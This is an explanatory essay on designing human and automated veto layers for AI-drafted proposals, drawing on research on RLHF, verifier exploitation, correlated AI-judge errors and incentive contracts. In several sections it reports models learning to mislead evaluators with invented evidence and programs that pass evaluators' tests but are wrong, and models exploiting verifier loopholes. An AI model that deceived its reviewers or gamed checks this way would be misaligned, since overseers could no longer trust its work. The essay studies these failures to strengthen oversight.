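Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, prove a general version of this point. In their model, an AI system revises its answer until an automated verifier scores it high enough or it runs out of attempts. Allowing more attempts never reduces the share of tasks that pass, but it can raise or lower the error rate among the passes. Requiring a higher score to pass doesn't always reduce that error rate either.

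They therefore ask experts to judge a sample of the answers that pass, and use the results to set the passing score and the number of attempts. In a test on questions about financial reports, the method eventually released 24% of answers without human review, with an error rate of about 1.2%. But it assumes that the AI system and the verifier don't change after the experts finish. A department that keeps adjusting its drafts to the director's latest decisions would break this assumption.

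Another test by Rao and colleagues is closer to the ten-drafts calculation. They replaced 20% of the answers in the key with "0", so a solution could match a replaced answer only by being wrong, unless the true answer was 0. A model that made two attempts at each problem matched a false answer 4.3% of the time, and one that made 16 attempts did so 28.1% of the time. If attempts are independent, a rate of 4.3% for two attempts implies about 30% for 16. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the two figures come from models with different training.

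### Training on approval

Training can build this kind of selection into the AI system that writes the drafts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers collect human ratings of a model's answers and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so its answers get high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a model's work before and after such training. On one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long text. On the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

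To predict how evaluators would rate answers to questions, the researchers used either earlier judgements of similar answers or general preferences between chatbots. For programming, a pilot study had found that evaluators ran only two or three simple tests on each program, so in training the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of the predicted ratings | Evaluator error: before → after | False passes: before → after |
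|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators made no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

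The remaining errors were harder to see. On the questions, the trained models cited invented or carefully selected evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, incorrect programs from the trained models passed all the tests evaluators wrote and were harder to read. One passed only 27% of the task's full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58%, but typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

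When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained models misled evaluators far less often, so the problem came from what the training rewarded. These results show that training on approval can make reviewers less accurate. But the models were tiny by 2026 standards and the evaluators had only minutes for each task, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a finance director with a week to read a budget would lose.

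Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies, published up to September 2026, of AI training with automated verifiers. They mainly conclude that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. The studies don't show how a human reviewer would cope, but they help explain which reviewer errors a model can exploit.

In one study, researchers reversed the verifier's verdict on a random 40% of questions. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the verdicts were right. In another study, the verifier wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python", and the trained model got only 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% without this loophole. A similar loophole that worked only half the time had no such effect. A director who makes many random mistakes may therefore be harder to exploit than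 one who makes a few predictable ones.

Models don't always find such loopholes. One study planted eight biases in AI judges, and the models in training never exploited two of them. In another, faulty software tests passed some incorrect programs, but these false passes didn't become more common during 800 steps of training.

A verifier's past error rate may also be a poor guide to its future one. In one of the studies, a verifier without an answer key recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In another, a weak AI judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. The share didn't rise with a stronger judge, so a more capable reviewer can help.

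### Two layers with the same blind spot

A second check is the obvious defence, but it helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose an automated check misses a share *p* = 10% of bad proposals, and the director, judging all of them on her own, would miss a share *q* = 20%. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

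| Correlation | Bad proposals that both miss | Share missed by the director among those that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, the director catches none of the bad proposals that pass the check. She would catch 80% of bad proposals if she saw them all, but the check has already stopped that 80%.

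Shared blind spots also make it easier to get a bad project through by screening drafts. If a department can predict how both the director and the check will respond, and screens ten independent drafts, a bad project gets past both 18% of the time when their misses are independent and 57% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The check is still useful in the second case, because the director alone would let a bad project through 89% of the time.

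By the same formula, the misses of the automated check and the human testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands had a correlation of about 0.09. The testers missed so much that the correlation could not have been higher than about 0.14, so 0.09 is stronger than it looks.

### How much language models' errors overlap

If the automated check and the drafting system are both language models, they may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

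When one model checks another and both would give the same wrong answer, the checker passes it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they would have missed themselves. A city that buys a better drafting system without updating the model that checks the drafts may see more sound proposals vetoed.

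Choosing a checker from another company may not be enough. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often pairs of models made the same mistakes than their accuracy would predict. All nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge rated 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a more capable model in another family. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

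Two studies from 2026 show what this means for panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

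*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the judges' errors had been independent. But Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

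More recent models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three models were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The errors of these and other leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models above reached 93.3% by themselves. A weaker checker may catch what a stronger one misses, but it also makes more mistakes.

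Forecasts can share errors too. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Overlapping training data may be one cause, but some of this correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If the city uses one language model for the forecast and another for the check, their agreement about a plan is still weaker evidence than it seems.

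### Seeing the automated verdict first

All of these correlations are between models. A human reviewer has a different background and may have different blind spots, which is a good reason to include one. But if the director sees the automated verdict before she forms her own, she may repeat some of the check's errors.

Suppose the check misses 10% of bad plans and the director misses 20%, independently. The check only advises her, so she sees every plan. Now let her follow its verdict half the time and judge for herself the other half. For every 1,000 bad plans:

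| | Missed by the check | Missed by the director | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges without seeing the verdict | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| She sees the verdict first | 100 | 150 | 60 |

Seeing the verdict makes her more accurate, because the check is more accurate than she is. But it also raises the correlation between her misses and the check's from 0 to about 0.42. If the city rejects any plan that fails the check or that she objects to, three times as many bad plans get through when she sees the verdict first. If the city measured only her error rate, it would conclude that showing her the verdict was an improvement.

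The size of the effect depends on how often she follows the check, and one half is just a guess. Agudo and colleagues found that people agree more often with a wrong suggestion if they see it first, which is consistent with this effect. The correlation could stay low if she used the verdict only as a reason to look more closely, but she is less likely to do that when the verdict is a pass.

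## When an expected veto keeps bad proposals from being submitted

In the calculations about screening drafts, a department with a bad project always tries to get it past the finance director, because trying takes no effort. If trying takes a lot of effort and she will probably say no, the department may not submit the project. Its expectation of a veto then helps the city by preventing a possible false pass.

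### The entry condition

Let *C* be the cost of submitting a proposal, *R* the reward to the proposer if it passes, and *e* the chance that a bad proposal passes. A proposer who knows that his proposal is bad, and who cares only about his average profit, submits it if

*eR* > *C*

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* with a company that has to run a $10 million trial before it can sell a drug. The trial passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it, and every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. If 20 ineffective drugs are then tested for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will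 be ineffective. The trial's error rates are the same in both cases, so we can't use them alone to judge how likely an approved drug is to be effective.

In the opening example, the finance director passes 10% of bad plans. If a 10% chance of approval isn't worth the trouble of submitting a plan, the departments keep the 20 bad plans to themselves and submit only the 80 good ones. She accepts 76 of these and mistakenly rejects 4. As in the bargaining examples, her record doesn't show what the veto achieves, because the bad plans it deterred were never submitted.

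### Rewards that depend on the evidence

A regulator may not know how many drugs are ineffective or how much a company would earn from one. Bates and colleagues propose a *statistical contract* for this case. The regulator offers a list of rules, each of which caps the company's earnings at an amount that depends on the trial result. The company chooses a rule, pays for the trial, and receives a licence to earn up to the cap for that result.

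The contract deters bad proposals if, under every rule on the list, a company with an ineffective drug would receive a licence worth, on average, no more than the trial costs. The licence's value divided by the trial's cost is then what statisticians call an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug is ineffective. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) points out that an ineffective drug scores 20 or more at most 5% of the time, and 100 or more at most 1% of the time. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the drug works, and the same score sets the limit on the company's reward.

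For a $10 million trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs, the licence can be worth up to $200 million. A company that hopes to earn $1 billion has to choose a test that passes only 1% of them. If trial results follow a normal distribution, the stricter test passes about 56% of effective drugs instead of 80%, but a company with an effective drug still prefers it, because it expects to earn $564 million instead of $160 million. Bates and colleagues prove that a company with an effective drug does best with an all-or-nothing licence and a false-pass rate equal to the trial's cost divided by the amount the company hopes to earn. The company chooses that rate in its own interest, so the regulator doesn't need to know how much it hopes to earn.

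They also prove that a contract gives the regulator the best worst-case result only if it deters companies from testing ineffective drugs. The worst case is a world in which nearly every drug is ineffective. If companies can profit from testing those drugs, the harm from the ones that pass outweighs the benefit from the few effective drugs.

The finance director can't copy this scheme exactly, because a veto lets her refuse a plan but not limit what a department gains from it. She could be stricter with plans that are worth more to the department, but she would have to estimate that value herself.

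### Stricter tests and looser tests

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) show in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* that making a test stricter does not always reduce false passes once the test is strict enough to deter bad proposals. In their model, drugs vary in effectiveness, and each company decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to include. At a critical threshold, a drug exactly as good as existing treatments is only just worth testing.

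If the test is stricter than the critical threshold, no company with a worse drug runs a trial, so there are no false passes to prevent. Making the test even stricter can only keep effective drugs from the public, either because they fail or because companies no longer test them. If the test is looser than the critical threshold, loosening it further can only increase false passes, but fewer effective drugs are lost. The best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one. How much looser it should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

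A looser test can also make the regulator look worse at recognising good drugs. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which many effective drugs are only slightly better than existing treatments. When the test becomes looser, companies start putting these drugs into trials, where they often fail, so the failure rate among effective drugs in trials rises. The regulator might conclude that the change was a mistake, even though more of the effective drugs reach the public.

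### What drug-approval figures suggest

Bates and colleagues apply the entry condition to three simplified versions of the approval rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the trials cost $50 million. From their figures we can work out how profitable approval would have to be before a company could break even by testing a placebo:

| What approval requires | Ineffective drugs that pass | Break-even profit |
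|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| A stronger result in one trial | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The approval standard in the top row deters all companies except those with extremely profitable drugs, while the standard in the bottom row barely deters a company whose drug would earn ordinary profits. The bottom row's standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve the drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

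Hossain and colleagues are less worried about loose tests. They find that the common 5% threshold is about right for a drug with typical revenue, and that a cancer drug with revenue of $5 billion could have a threshold between 10% and 20%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about cost. Their fixed cost for a typical cancer drug, including research and development, is about $650 million, which is 13% of $5 billion, compared with 1% for a cost of $50 million.

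The larger figure makes sense for a company that hasn't started work on a drug. But a company with an abandoned drug has already paid for the research, so only the cost of the trial can deter it. A city department with an old, unused plan is in the same position.

These calculations use estimates of costs and earnings, not records of which drugs companies decided against testing, so they show when deterrence could work but not whether it does. Bates and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which would make bluffing less attractive.

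### Proposers who aren't sure

The entry condition assumes that the proposer knows his proposal is bad. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, consider companies that have only a belief about whether their drugs work. In the example with a $10 million trial and a $100 million reward, a company that is certain its drug doesn't work won't run the trial, but one that gives its drug even a 6.7% chance of working will. By Shi and colleagues' formula, up to 47% of approved drugs could then be ineffective.

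If effective drugs still pass 56% of the time but the false-pass rate is 1% instead of 5%, only companies that give their drugs at least a 16% chance of working would apply, and at most about 8% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Shi and colleagues conclude that a threshold of *C*/*R*, which is strict enough when companies know whether their drugs work, is typically too loose when they don't.

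A small change in the test can also greatly change the share of approved drugs that are ineffective. In one of Shi and colleagues' simulations, a trial costs 10 and approval is worth 25. One company in ten has a drug with a 30% chance of being ineffective, and for the rest the chance is 80%. The more confident companies start applying when the test passes 16% of ineffective drugs, and the others join them when it passes about 32%. We calculate that the share of approved drugs that are ineffective then jumps from about 16% to almost 60%. A regulator who had gradually loosened the test until then would have seen little harm and had no warning of the jump.

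Companies that dislike risk are easier to deter because they need better odds before they will pay for a trial. Shi and colleagues find that a regulator can therefore use a looser test for them. But if she underestimates how much they dislike risk, she may set a test so strict that no company applies, even those with effective drugs.

### Stopping when the results look good

A proposer can also improve the odds of approval by choosing when to stop collecting evidence. If a company checks its results after every batch of patients and stops as soon as they look good, an ordinary 5% test passes more than 5% of ineffective drugs. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes contracts that still deter such a company from proposing ineffective drugs. The contracts use a running score that averages at most 1 for an ineffective drug,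 whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop.

An ineffective drug has at most a 1/4 chance of ever reaching a score of 4, and at most a 1/8 chance of ever reaching 8. The regulator can therefore promise a payment at each level, as long as the sum of each payment divided by its level is no more than the entry cost. If entry costs 10, she could pay 10 when the score first reaches 4 and another 60 when it first reaches 8, because 10/4 + 60/8 = 10.

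This would suit approvals that come in stages. The city could let a department try its plan in one district and extend it to others as evidence accumulates. But the department must not be able to throw away a poor score and start over without paying the entry cost again.

### When a submission costs almost nothing

Drug trials deter bluffing because they are expensive no matter who writes the application. Written proposals lack this deterrent if an AI system can draft them for almost nothing. If a submission costs 0.01 and success is worth 100, the director would have to approve fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad proposals to deter them.

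A human reviewer is unlikely to be this accurate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. Even if a director were accurate enough, it would be hard to prove. The city would have to send her about 30,000 bad proposals and see her reject every one to be 95% confident that her false-pass rate was below 0.01%.

If she accepts 10% of bad plans, as in the opening example, a proposer can expect one success for every ten bad plans he submits, at a total cost of 0.1. Suppose 2,000 bad plans arrive alongside the 80 good ones. She accepts 76 good plans and 200 bad ones, so 28% of accepted plans are good, compared with 97.4% before. This assumes she reviews the last of the 2,080 plans as carefully as the first.

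The city could make it hard to submit a proposal again by asking for evidence that software can't produce, such as a soil survey or a builder's signed quote. This helps only if the reviewer can tell a real survey from an invented one. It also means that people with good proposals have to pay for a survey.

### Fees, deposits, penalties and limits

The city could also attach a price to the submission itself. Suppose drafting is free, approval is worth 100 to a department, and the director passes 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Here is what it would take to make a bad plan unprofitable, and what this would cost a department with a good plan (own example):

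| Deterrent | Amount needed | Average cost to a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for every submission | 10 | 10 |
| Deposit that the city keeps if she rejects the plan | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Penalty if an accepted plan turns out badly | 200 | 0 to 9.5 |

A fee is simple, but it keeps a department from submitting good plans that are worth less than about 10.5 to it. If the city instead charged 10% of each plan's value to its department, the fee would no longer discourage small plans, but someone would have to estimate that value.

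A deposit deters far fewer good plans, because the director seldom rejects them. But it relies on her judgement. If she missed bad plans as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, the deposit would have to be about 635, more than six times what approval is worth. Departments that dislike risk might then withhold even good plans.

The penalty in the table assumes that the city discovers half of the bad plans it adopts. On average, the proposer of a bad plan that passes then earns 100 and pays 100 in penalties. The size of the penalty doesn't depend on how many bad plans the director passes, so liability can deter bad proposals even when the reviewer is bad at spotting them. However, the city must find out how plans worked, and the proposer must be able to pay. Proposers of good plans pay nothing if the city never wrongly blames their plans. If it wrongly blames 5% of the good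 plans it accepts, they pay 9.5 on average, almost as much as the fee.

Shi and colleagues' simulations also suggest that companies that doubt their drugs tend not to submit them when an approved but ineffective drug would earn much less than an effective one.

A lasting reputation can deter bad proposals the way a deposit does. If a department would lose future opportunities worth more than 11.1 after a rejection, it won't risk submitting a bad plan. Chugg and colleagues cite a model by Nguyen and colleagues in which the tester uses future access to testing to influence what people submit. The threat of losing future opportunities has less effect on a builder who wants only one contract, or on anyone who can return under another name. It may also discourage departments from submitting unusual plans that are good but hard to judge.

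Limits on the number of submissions work differently. If each department may submit one plan a year, a department with a good plan won't use its one submission on a bad plan. But a department with only bad plans loses nothing by submitting one, and a department with three good plans has to hold two back. A limit therefore saves the director time more reliably than it improves the plans, and it has neither effect if proposers can open new accounts.

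### Letting proposers choose their test

The city may lose fewer good plans if it offers more than one way to apply. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes a menu of contracts, each with its own threshold, reward and cost. The contract a proposer chooses reveals something about how confident he is.

Suppose success is worth 100, and the only test available costs 10 and passes 80% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. As in the drug example, a proposer applies if he thinks his proposal has at least a 6.7% chance of being good, and up to 47% of accepted proposals could be bad. Now add a stricter test that costs 4 and passes 56% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones. Proposers who give their proposals a chance of about 5.4% to 10.2% choose the stricter test, and more confident proposers choose the lenient one. At most 36% of the proposals that pass the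 lenient test are then bad, compared with at most 24% of those that pass the stricter test. Everyone who would have applied before still applies, and a proposer who knows his proposal is bad still takes neither test.

### Deterring an AI system

These costs don't affect an AI system directly, because the department or company that operates it pays the fee. The operator may respond by letting the system submit less. Contracts can also bind the firm that supplies a system. For example, Chugg and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal for contracts that protect users when an AI provider secretly replaces its model with a worse one.

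Developers could also penalize rejected proposals during training. If a system scores 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection or for submitting nothing, submitting never lowers its score. If a rejection instead loses it 1/9 of a point, submitting raises its average score only when the chance of approval is above 10%. But this still trains the system on approval, so it may also learn to hold back good proposals that the director tends to reject.

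Fees and deposits also work less well when a department can predict her verdict. If the department can choose among ten independent drafts, a bad project passes 65% of the time instead of 10%, so the fee needed to deter it rises from 10 to 65. A penalty for bad outcomes could stay the same, but a flood barrier may take years to fail, and by then the city may have replaced the system that proposed it. The penalty still deters if the department or company behind the system expects to be there to pay it.

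## Designing and testing a veto layer

Fees, deposits and penalties change what a department gains by submitting a plan. The city can also change what the finance director reads in a review, when she reads it and what she may do about it. Each change corrects a particular distortion but has its own drawbacks, so no single design suits every city.

### Independent evidence and a first judgement

A director can still benefit from a quick check of her own when a department designs its flood study to reach her threshold. In the earlier example, the check raised her correct decisions from 70 in 100 to 80. If false passes and false vetoes are equally harmful, the check is worth buying as long as it costs less than a tenth of the harm from one wrong decision. It can be much smaller than the department's study, but the department must not choose the questions it covers, so the director's office should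 pick and pay the engineer who runs it.

A reviewer who sees the automated verdict first tends to repeat its mistakes. An easy remedy is to have her record her own verdict before she sees the automated one.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's assessment together with the image. The other eight gave their own assessment first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

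| | AI assessment shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI system had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI system was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI system was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

The second and third rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. Judging first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI system, whether or not it was right. Since it was right 94% of the time, they gained nothing overall. With so few participants, the four-point gain when the system was wrong could be due to chance. For findings that need urgent care, judging first made little difference.

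Judging first took no extra time, but it made the advice less useful. The radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI system, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion on such disagreements. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also gave their own assessment first, but they then moved about halfway towards the AI system's advice on average, and further under time pressure. Recording a first judgement therefore doesn't guarantee an independent final decision. The city could keep the director's first verdict on file and ask her for a written reason whenever she drops an objection after seeing the recommendation.

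Hiding the advice altogether would often be a mistake. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. Reviewers with AI assistance followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt. Having reviewers judge a case before seeing the advice makes most sense when their main task is to catch what the system misses.

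### Unpredictable reviewers and audits

In the earlier calculation, a department that screened ten drafts got 65% of its bad projects past a single director. Rotating reviewers lowers that share. Suppose two directors with unrelated blind spots share the work, and the department learns which one will read its plan only after submitting it. If it submits the draft most likely to pass, 49% of its bad projects get through. With five directors, 33% do (own example).

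Rotation doesn't help if all five directors overlook exaggerated benefits, so they should come from different professions. With rotation, honest departments also get less consistent verdicts and learn less about what the city wants, and each director knows less about any one department's history.

The city can also pick some approved plans at random and have specialists check every figure before it spends any money. If the specialists catch 90% of bad plans but audit only one approved plan in ten, a department with ten drafts still gets 59% of its bad projects through. Audits on this scale catch few bad plans, but they can deter departments from submitting them if being caught leads to a large enough loss. When approval is worth 100 to a department, that loss has to be about 1,000 if the city audits one plan in ten, and about 120 if it audits half of them. These amounts don't depend on how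 well the department predicts the director, because it still has to get past the specialists.

The evidence that unpredictability helps is indirect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a loophole that worked only half the time did little damage, so a drafting system might also fail to learn to exploit a mistake that only some reviewers make. But randomness made honest decision markets worse, so the city should choose at random which plans to audit, not which plans to accept.

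### A menu in place of one plan

Neither rotation nor audits help when the director vetoes a plan because the departments misjudged what she wanted. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) shows that a proposer in this position usually does better by offering several options and letting the reviewer choose one or keep the status quo.

Suppose the departments want to spend 10 million more than last year. The director's ideal increase is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 million, and only she knows it. Each side's loss is the square of the result's distance from its ideal (own example):

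| What the departments offer | Chance that she accepts something | Average extra spending | Her average loss | Departments' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for 6.7 | 67% | 4.4 | 3.7 | 40.7 |
| A choice of 5 or 10 | 75% | 5.0 | 2.1 | 37.5 |
| Any amount up to 10 | 100% | 5.0 | 0 | 33.3 |

The departments' best single offer is a plan for 6.7. The director vetoes it if her ideal is below about 3.3, even though both sides might have preferred a smaller plan to none. Adding a second option leaves both sides better off on average. If she can pick any amount, she always gets her ideal, and the departments still prefer this to making a single offer.

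Kartik and colleagues prove that a proposer does best to offer the reviewer the full range if he dislikes risk enough, or if her ideal is no more likely to be close to his than far from it. If he doesn't mind risk and thinks the reviewer probably wants nearly as much as he does, he does best to offer only his favourite option. Proposers should therefore be more flexible when they expect more disagreement. Models of delegation to experts, by contrast, usually recommend giving more freedom to people who share one's aims.

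Some institutions already use menus. A US prosecutor can let a jury choose between murder and manslaughter, and a search committee can put forward several candidates. But the results on menus are theoretical. They also assume that the reviewer knows what she wants, and a menu won't show her a hidden flaw in the flood barrier.

Departments also have no reason to offer a menu if they already know the director's limits. If they know that her ideal is 3 million, they will ask for 6 million, and if a rule requires two options, they will submit plans for 6 and 6.1 million. The city would have to set the levels itself, such as 3, 6 and 10 million. An AI system can draft three versions quickly, but someone still has to forecast, check and read each one, and the departments may put little work into the versions they dislike.

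### Vetoes that need a reason

Some vetoes are wrong because the director misjudges a plan, and others because she wants to build a reputation for strictness. The city could limit both by allowing a veto only if she gives a reason that someone else can check, such as a cost that the plan leaves out.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a rule of this kind on two fairly small language models acting as reviewers. In each task, a proposal selected one of seven options. The best option did the most good overall without breaking a fixed constraint. In the spatial tasks, the options were policies that suited seven interest groups to different degrees, and the constraint protected one of the groups. In the portfolio tasks, the options were sets of public projects, and the constraint set a budget and a minimum level of service for a protected group.

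The reviewer recommended an option, and Ali applied the same recommendation in two ways. Under unrestricted review, it always replaced the proposal. Under the evidence requirement, it did so only if the reviewer had correctly shown that the proposal broke the rule and that the replacement did not. The table shows how much the requirement raised or lowered the share of cases that ended with the best option, in percentage points:

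| Task | Reviewer | Proposal was already the best | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal was allowed but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

With either model, unrestricted review spoiled 85 of the 96 correct spatial proposals, and the evidence requirement preserved them all. In the portfolio tasks, however, reviewers could often improve a mediocre proposal, and the requirement prevented this. For portfolio proposals that broke no rule, the requirement helped overall only if more than 46% (for Qwen) or 68% (for Mistral) of them were already the best option.

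In a further test, Ali gave the reviewers an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate each proposal. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, and neither model escalated any proposals.

These reviewers were not human, and they could impose their own choice, whereas the finance director can only reject plans. A competent director wouldn't reject 85 good plans out of 96, so the city can't use those figures, but it can do the same calculation with its own. In the opening example, she vetoed 18 bad plans and 4 good ones. Suppose she could have given checkable grounds for vetoing 12 of the bad plans and 1 of the good ones. Requiring such grounds for every veto would then let through 3 good plans and 6 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad plan does less than half as much harm as a good plan does good.

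Under a softer rule, a veto would be final if the reason for it could be checked, and any other veto would go to a second reviewer. Ali suggests a similar arrangement but didn't test it.

Departments can also use a published list of grounds to see what they can ignore, and submit a plan that meets every item but is useless in other ways. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) gives an example in which several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed.

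### Training without approvals, or doing without the veto

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when developers train AI systems on human feedback, the errors left in the systems' work are ones human reviewers are unlikely to catch. The claim rests more on argument than measurement, but it fits Wen and colleagues' experimental results.

The city should therefore keep its supplier from training the system on the director's verdicts. It should also stop choosing between versions of the system by their approval rates, which has the same effect. This leaves the city with little feedback. The director gives a verdict on every plan, but it may take years to learn whether a plan worked, and a city that audits 40 plans a year gets only 40 results. The city also can't stop the staff who write the system's instructions from remembering what she rejected.

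Removing the veto eliminates the incentive to please whoever holds it. In the pandering model, delegation works best when the department would choose the right project but ignores other uses for the money. For departments with other aims, the city could audit plans after they start, if it can still reverse them.

Suppose again that 20 of 100 plans are bad, and the city audits every plan after a quarter of the harm has occurred. By then the bad plans are easy to recognise, and the city cancels them all. This avoids the equivalent of 15 full losses without stopping any good plans. The director's veto avoids 18 losses but also blocks 4 good plans. If both cost the same to run, the later audit is better when the harm from a bad plan is less than 1.33 times the benefit of a good one. Auditing only a fifth of the plans would avoid 3 losses, unless the risk of an audit deterred departments from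 submitting bad plans. A later audit is of little use for a flood barrier, because the city can't easily undo one.

### Why the veto rate is a poor guide

As the bargaining examples showed, a veto that the director never uses may be powerful or useless. Here are three versions of the city with 80 good and 20 bad projects, in none of which the director rejects anything (own example):

| What happens | Accepted plans that are good | Would she catch an ordinary planted error? |
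|---|---|---|
| Departments know what she would reject and drop their bad projects | 100% | Usually |
| Departments redraft their bad projects until she will pass them | 80% | Usually |
| She signs everything without reading it | 80% | No |

Planting errors in the plans can reveal that a director isn't reading them. The only way to tell whether the departments have dropped their bad projects or learned how to get them past her is to check the plans she has accepted.

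### Planting errors

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners then see threats more often, which should help them stay alert, and they get regular feedback. The software also scores them, and at many airports EU rules require those who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

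Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the planted threats, and earlier studies reported roughly 80% to 90%. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of the planted images judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who spots the fake may get credit for finding a threat that she would have missed in a real bag.

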